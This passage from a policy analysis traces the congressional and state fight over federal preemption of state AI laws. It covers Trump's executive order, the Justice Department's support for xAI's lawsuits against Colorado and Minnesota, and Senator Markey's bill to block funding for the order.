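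The "four corners" are usually the chair and the senior minority member of the relevant committee in each chamber. For AI regulation, they would probably include Senator Cantwell, who had helped lead the fight against Cruz's provision. Under this custom, her objection could keep the measure out before any senator voted. Markey was an ordinary member of the Commerce Committee and not one of the four.

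House Armed Services is similarly careful when it drafts its own version. To avoid delay, it typically requires a letter from another committee's chair before a member offers an amendment in that committee's area, according to a companion Congressional Research Service *Defense Primer* (2025) on the NDAA process. House leaders could have overruled Rogers, since the four-corners practice is only a custom, but they would have been adding a measure to his bill that he did not want.

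Rogers also came to doubt that the measure had the votes. By early December he was saying that it had "lost its momentum" and "doesn't have enough support" (Adams, 2025, *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA*). The two objections are connected, because the custom keeps out disputes that could make the defense bill lose its bipartisan support.

Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, opposed the proposal too, calling it a giveaway to large technology companies. His Republican counterpart, Roger Wicker of Mississippi, said he had not "been focusing on" the issue. At least two of the four committee leaders negotiating the bill therefore opposed preemption.

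Other Republicans on the defense committees had doubts. Rob Wittman of Virginia predicted that the moratorium was "going to be out" and said Congress should not replace state rules without "a really thoughtful framework". Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota said states did "a very good job" of looking after local concerns. Both spoke on November 20, the day Markey and Warren sent their letter, so the letter is unlikely to explain their views.

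### Governors, legislators and House Democrats

Republicans outside Washington made the same case. Florida governor Ron DeSantis called the plan "a subsidy to Big Tech" that would stop states from protecting children and controlling data centers' use of power and water. But some Republican governors seem to have become more cautious after Trump endorsed the plan. Sarah Huckabee Sanders had fought the summer moratorium, but when Adams asked about the new one, her office praised Trump's leadership on AI and did not repeat her objection.

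State legislators and attorneys general continued to oppose preemption. MeriTalk reported that more than 280 lawmakers from both parties had signed a letter to Congress, and MacKenzie later put the number above 290 in *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*. Only 260 had opposed the summer moratorium. A bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general wrote on November 25, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban on State* (2025), slightly fewer than the 40 who had written in the spring.

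No document shows that these letters changed a particular vote. But Thune said on December 2 that the White House was trying to find something that "preserves states' rights", which suggests that the states' objections had reached Republican leaders.

House Democrats had less power over the result. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) voted by a supermajority to oppose preemption in the NDAA. On November 26, about 80 House Democrats sent a letter, published by the Office of Representative Matsui (2025), opposing both the moratorium and the expected executive order. They argued that clear rules help innovation by earning public trust, and noted that OpenAI and Meta had praised California's SB 53. Insurance Journal listed both companies among those arguing for preemption. These positions are compatible, because OpenAI had praised the law as a path toward "harmonization with the federal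 government", but the companies' praise weakens any claim that SB 53 was unworkable. The letter was further evidence of Democratic unity, though Republicans on the defense committees had already voiced their doubts when it appeared.

### How much did Markey's letter matter?

On December 8, Markey claimed a share of the victory, saying "We defeated Big Tech's lobbying" to put the moratorium in the defense bill (Office of Senator Markey, *Senator Markey Statement on Trump Announcing Executive Order on Preempting State AI*, 2025). This is fair as a claim about a broad coalition. His promise to "continue to lead a bipartisan coalition" is harder to support from his part in the NDAA fight, because his letter was signed by two Democrats and sent only to Democrats. Transformer credits the defeat to child safety groups, Trump allies such as Bannon, AI safety advocates and the left, and does not mention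 Markey.

Markey's own vote was not much of a threat to Republican leaders either. He voted against the final NDAA even though it left preemption out. *Markey Opposes Defense Spending Bill That Puts Warfare Over Health Care* (Office of Senator Markey, 2025) cites military spending and Trump's use of force as his reasons. The letter could have mattered more to Democrats who usually support the defense bill, by making it harder for them to accept preemption in order to pass the bill. But no public count exists of how many agreed to the letter's request, and no Democratic senator is known to have changed position because of it.

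## What would Markey's bill do about Trump's executive order, and where do both stand?

President Trump signed his executive order on December 11, 2025, four days after negotiators released a defense bill without preemption. The order told federal agencies to sue states, withhold grants from them and look for ways to override their AI laws under existing federal statutes, but it did not cancel any state law. Markey promised that day to "use every tool available" against it (*Senator Markey Statement on Trump AI Regulation Moratorium Executive Order*, 2025). On December 17 he introduced the States' Right to Regulate AI Act (S. 3557), which would stop agencies from spending money on the order.

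### What the order tells agencies to do

*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump's executive order, gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The task force can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful.

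The Commerce Department had 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish a review naming "onerous" state laws. The review must at least identify laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs" and laws whose disclosure rules might violate the First Amendment. The second category could include California's SB 53 if the department decides that the safety reports the law requires are compelled speech.

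A state with a law on that list would lose its share of BEAD's "non-deployment" money, which is what is left after paying to build networks. Other agencies must consider attaching similar conditions to their discretionary grants. To qualify for those grants, a state would have to refrain from passing a conflicting AI law or sign a binding agreement not to enforce one while the grant lasts. These conditions can cover a law that the task force has challenged, so a state's grants could be at risk as soon as the Justice Department sues, before any judge has ruled.

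The order also requires the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state rules. The FTC must explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful answers. The theory is that a company obeying such a state law would be deceiving its customers.

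The order also lists exemptions for child safety, data centers and computing infrastructure, and states' own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions appear only in section 8, which asks two White House advisers to draft a bill for Congress, and they limit only what that bill may preempt. Nothing in the order prevents the task force from suing over a child safety law or the Commerce Department from putting one on its list.

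### The administration's reasons and the legal objection

Trump presented the order as a stopgap until Congress passed the "minimally burdensome national standard" he wanted. In the meantime, his administration would "check the most onerous and excessive laws" from the states. In the order, he objected to the cost of a patchwork of state laws, and argued that some of them force companies to build ideological bias into their models and that some regulate conduct beyond the state's borders.

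The White House describes the task force's targets as "unconstitutional, preempted, or otherwise unlawful" state laws. But the order starts from whether a law is inconsistent with the president's policy of minimal regulation, a test that many state laws could fail and still be legal.

The main legal objection to Trump's order is that a president can't displace state law alone. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, state law gives way to the Constitution, treaties and federal statutes, including regulations that Congress has authorized an agency to make, but not to a presidential policy. Markey called the order an "illegal power grab" and said he was confident that the courts would strike it down.

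His charge is too broad when applied to the lawsuits. The federal government may ask a court to find a state law unconstitutional, and the law stands unless the judge agrees. But the interstate commerce argument would be difficult to win. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California keep its ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the cost fell on farmers in other states.

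The objection is stronger against the funding conditions. Congress decides what states must do to receive federal grants, and the Senate had voted in July to remove a provision tying broadband money to AI laws. That vote did not forbid the Commerce Department from trying to impose such conditions, but it left the department without a clear statute to rely on. The order reflects this difficulty by making states ineligible only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". The regulators' assignments have similar weaknesses, since the FCC's authority over wire and radio communications may not extend to AI models, and an FTC policy statement would not bind a court.

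Markey's prediction about the courts also faces a practical obstacle. Most of the order instructs federal officials, so a state may be unable to challenge anything until an agency sues it or denies it money. No court appears to have ruled on the order itself.

### How far the administration has carried it out

The Justice Department acted first against Colorado. Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued over the state's algorithmic discrimination law on April 9, 2026, and the department asked to join two weeks later, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. PPC Land (2026) called this the first time the federal government had directly joined a lawsuit against a state AI law. The department argued that the law violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by requiring developers to "discriminate based on race, sex, religion, and other protected characteristics", as Bloomberg Government's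 *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) reported.

The pause in enforcement that followed was a limited success because it protected xAI from the law without settling whether the law was constitutional. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on the company's request for an injunction, and xAI agreed not to make that request until the state finished writing its rules.

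Minnesota has done better so far. In spring 2026 it banned "nudification" technology, which generates realistic images of intimate body parts that were not in the original picture, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, five days before the ban took effect, and the Justice Department backed the company (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). A general ban protects children as well as adults, so the case suggests that the exemptions in section 8 do little to restrain the department's lawyers.

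On September 4, a federal judge refused to block the Minnesota law. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge found that xAI had waited too long to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that the judge found "without hesitation" that the balance of equities favored the state. The ruling did not address whether xAI was likely to win its First Amendment claim. The company appealed the same day.

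Progress on the rest of the order is harder to trace. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted in April that the Commerce Department's review was due by March 11. It is unclear whether the department has published it. A missing review would hold up other parts of the order, because states lose broadband money only if the review lists their laws, and the FCC's 90-day deadline for starting its proceeding begins only when that list is published.

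The broadband money has been slow to arrive for every state. About $20 billion was still on hold in June, when Arielle Roth, head of the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, promised guidance "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). Neenan reported in *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) that in September state officials had mixed feelings about a new policy notice, and the agency said more guidance on non-deployment funds was not coming soon.

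California accepted its BEAD funding in November but disputed the conditions. According to *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026), the state wanted to keep enforcing its laws on net neutrality and "carrier of last resort" duties, which require a phone company to serve everyone in its area. The administration was therefore using broadband grants to pressure states over their laws, but this dispute was not about AI.

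### What a funding ban would stop

Markey's bill, the U.S. Senate's *States' Right to Regulate AI Act* (2025), has one operative sentence. It identifies Trump's executive order by title and date and provides that "No Federal funds may be used to implement, administer, or enforce" it. The Constitution forbids the government to spend money that Congress has not appropriated, so Congress can halt an activity by cutting off its funding. Under the bill, the order's text would remain in place, but agencies could not pay staff to work on it.

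| Part of the order | What the ban would stop | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Task force | Running the task force and bringing cases under the order | Suits by companies, and federal suits under other laws |
| Commerce review | Further work on the list and referrals to the task force | Any findings the department has already published |
| Broadband money | Denying a state funds over its AI laws because of the order | Other grant conditions and delays |
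| Other grants | Reviews of whether to add AI conditions | Conditions that an agency's own grant laws support |
| FCC and FTC | Work that the agencies do to carry out the order | Their existing powers to make rules and enforce the law |
| Proposal for Congress | Further staff work on the proposal | Congress's power to pass preemption |

The ban would probably work best against the order's condition on broadband funding, because the Commerce Department has no obvious reason, apart from the order, to examine a state's AI laws before releasing money for internet access. But the ban would not force the department to release that money, so a state could keep its AI laws and still be left waiting for its grant.

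Lawsuits would be much harder for the bill to stop. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche joined the Colorado case under a federal statute that lets the government intervene in equal protection cases of "general public importance", according to PPC Land. If Markey's bill had already been law, the Justice Department could have argued that it was acting under that statute, not the order. A court would then have had to decide why the department had joined the case. xAI's own suit would have continued either way, because the company pays for it.

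The bill names a single order, so Trump could also try to avoid the ban by issuing a new one under a different title, and Markey would then need another bill.

### Repeal instead of a funding ban

Senator Schatz and Representative Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, introduced the GUARDRAILS Act, a different response to the order, in March 2026. The House version's official title begins "To repeal the Executive order", according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 8031 (119th) Congressional Activities*. Senator Murphy's office said the Senate version would prohibit the order from taking effect, so that states would not lose federal funds for passing AI safeguards.

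Markey's bill would ban funding to carry out the order but leave its instructions to agencies in place, so officials could resume work if a later Congress lifted the ban. The repeal bill would go further by withdrawing those instructions. In practice the two bills have similar limits, because repeal would not take away the Justice Department's power to join lawsuits under other statutes or stop Trump from signing a replacement.

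The order's opponents also split between the two bills. Markey had ten cosponsors, nine Democrats and the independent Bernie Sanders, while Schatz began with five, all Democrats. No senator was on both lists, so 17 supported one bill or the other. Cantwell, who had helped lead the fight over the budget bill, was not among them.

The party breakdown in AIP's *States' Right to Regulate AI Act of 2025* shows that no Republican joined Markey's bill. Axios' *Senate Dems fight back on Trump's AI order* (2025) reported that many Republicans in Congress wanted states to be able to regulate AI while there were no federal standards, but that they were unlikely to support these Democratic efforts. Republicans who had voted to strike a provision from a budget bill might well have been unwilling to defund an order Trump had signed.

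The Senate referred Markey's bill to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, on the day Markey introduced it. According to Legisletter's *S. 3557*, by about May 2026 the committee had taken no action, no new cosponsors had signed on, and only two of Markey's 12 Democratic colleagues on the committee were among the bill's supporters. The bill will expire with the current Congress on January 3, 2027, unless it passes first.

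### The amendment to the spending package

If the bill had passed on its own, Trump would almost certainly have vetoed it, and Markey lacked the votes to override him. So Markey filed the same text as an amendment to a package of spending bills. If Congress had adopted the amendment, Trump would have had to accept the ban or veto the money for several departments. Backers of preemption had just tried a similar tactic with the defense bill.

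Markey promised to push for a vote "as part of any appropriations legislation" (Senator Markey's office, *Senator Markey Introduces Legislation to Block Trump's Executive Order*, 2025). The amendment was still pending on January 7, 2026, when Broadband Breakfast expected the Senate to take up the appropriations package within days (*New Senate Bill Would Halt Federal Funding for Trump's AI Executive Order*, 2026). The package that came up the following week would have been a good fit for the amendment because it funded the Justice and Commerce departments, which carry out much of the order.

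But filing an amendment does not entitle a senator to a vote. The Congressional Record lists other amendments to the package as "ordered to lie on the table", meaning they stay there unless a senator can call them up, which usually takes an agreement between party leaders. There is no sign that Markey's amendment got a vote on this package or any later one.

On January 12, Markey voted against moving forward with the package. The reasons he gave included offshore wind, Venezuelan oil and prosecutions of Trump's opponents, but not the AI order (Senator Markey's office, 2026). The Senate passed the package 82–15 three days later (Picon and Willson, 2026, *Congress OKs spending package without protecting Colorado research lab*). If the package had included the ban, its effect might have been temporary, because provisions in annual spending laws normally lapse at the end of the fiscal year unless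 their wording clearly makes them permanent.

### New federal proposals in 2026

The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 was apparently the preemption proposal that section 8 of the order had called for. Markey said Congress should pass his bill "to put power back into the hands of people" (Senator Markey's office, 2026). The bill would have countered the order but not the framework, because its ban on agency spending would not stop Congress from passing a preemption law.

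Some Democrats were willing to consider preemption. Lori Trahan, a House Democrat from Markey's state, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, drafted the Great American AI Act, which would have preempted state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. In July Obernolte introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, with Trahan as a cosponsor. It would have set uniform rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for developers of the most advanced models, partly to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

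Congress was slow to act on any of this. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17.

By December, three of the most ambitious proposals would have left stronger state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". One was Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, which came only six months after she had proposed a three-year freeze. Obernolte had not formally joined the new version. Another, the MONITOR Act, would require federal approval before a company could release an advanced model. It came from Adam Schiff of California, a cosponsor of Markey's funding ban. The third, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI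 companies, and was the only one of the three with a Republican backer.

All three would create a federal regulator with power to block dangerous models, so Washington could now have a role even if state laws were left alone. The administration had also moved toward closer supervision. Hashim and colleagues wrote that Schiff's licensing plan would in effect formalize the administration's current approach, and that a White House body had given leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. This closer supervision is in tension with Trump's order, which objected to "cumbersome regulation".

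Markey had spent much of the year working on his own federal AI rules. In July he released an AI Accountability Agenda covering workers, children, civil rights, health care, data centers and the distribution of wealth from AI. The announcement from Senator Markey's office (2026) lists 11 bills and drafts, including the AI Civil Rights Act and a plan to require a federal certificate to build a data center. It does not mention the States' Right to Regulate AI Act.

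Markey took the same agenda to a conference in Washington on December 1. He called the 2026 midterm elections a referendum on AI and data centers, and warned that voters would remain unsatisfied if their representatives had nothing to show in two years, according to Saxena (2026), in *Author of the 1996 Telecom Act, Sen. Markey*. Democrats will control Congress from January, so he could reintroduce the funding ban under friendlier leadership. Trump could still veto it.
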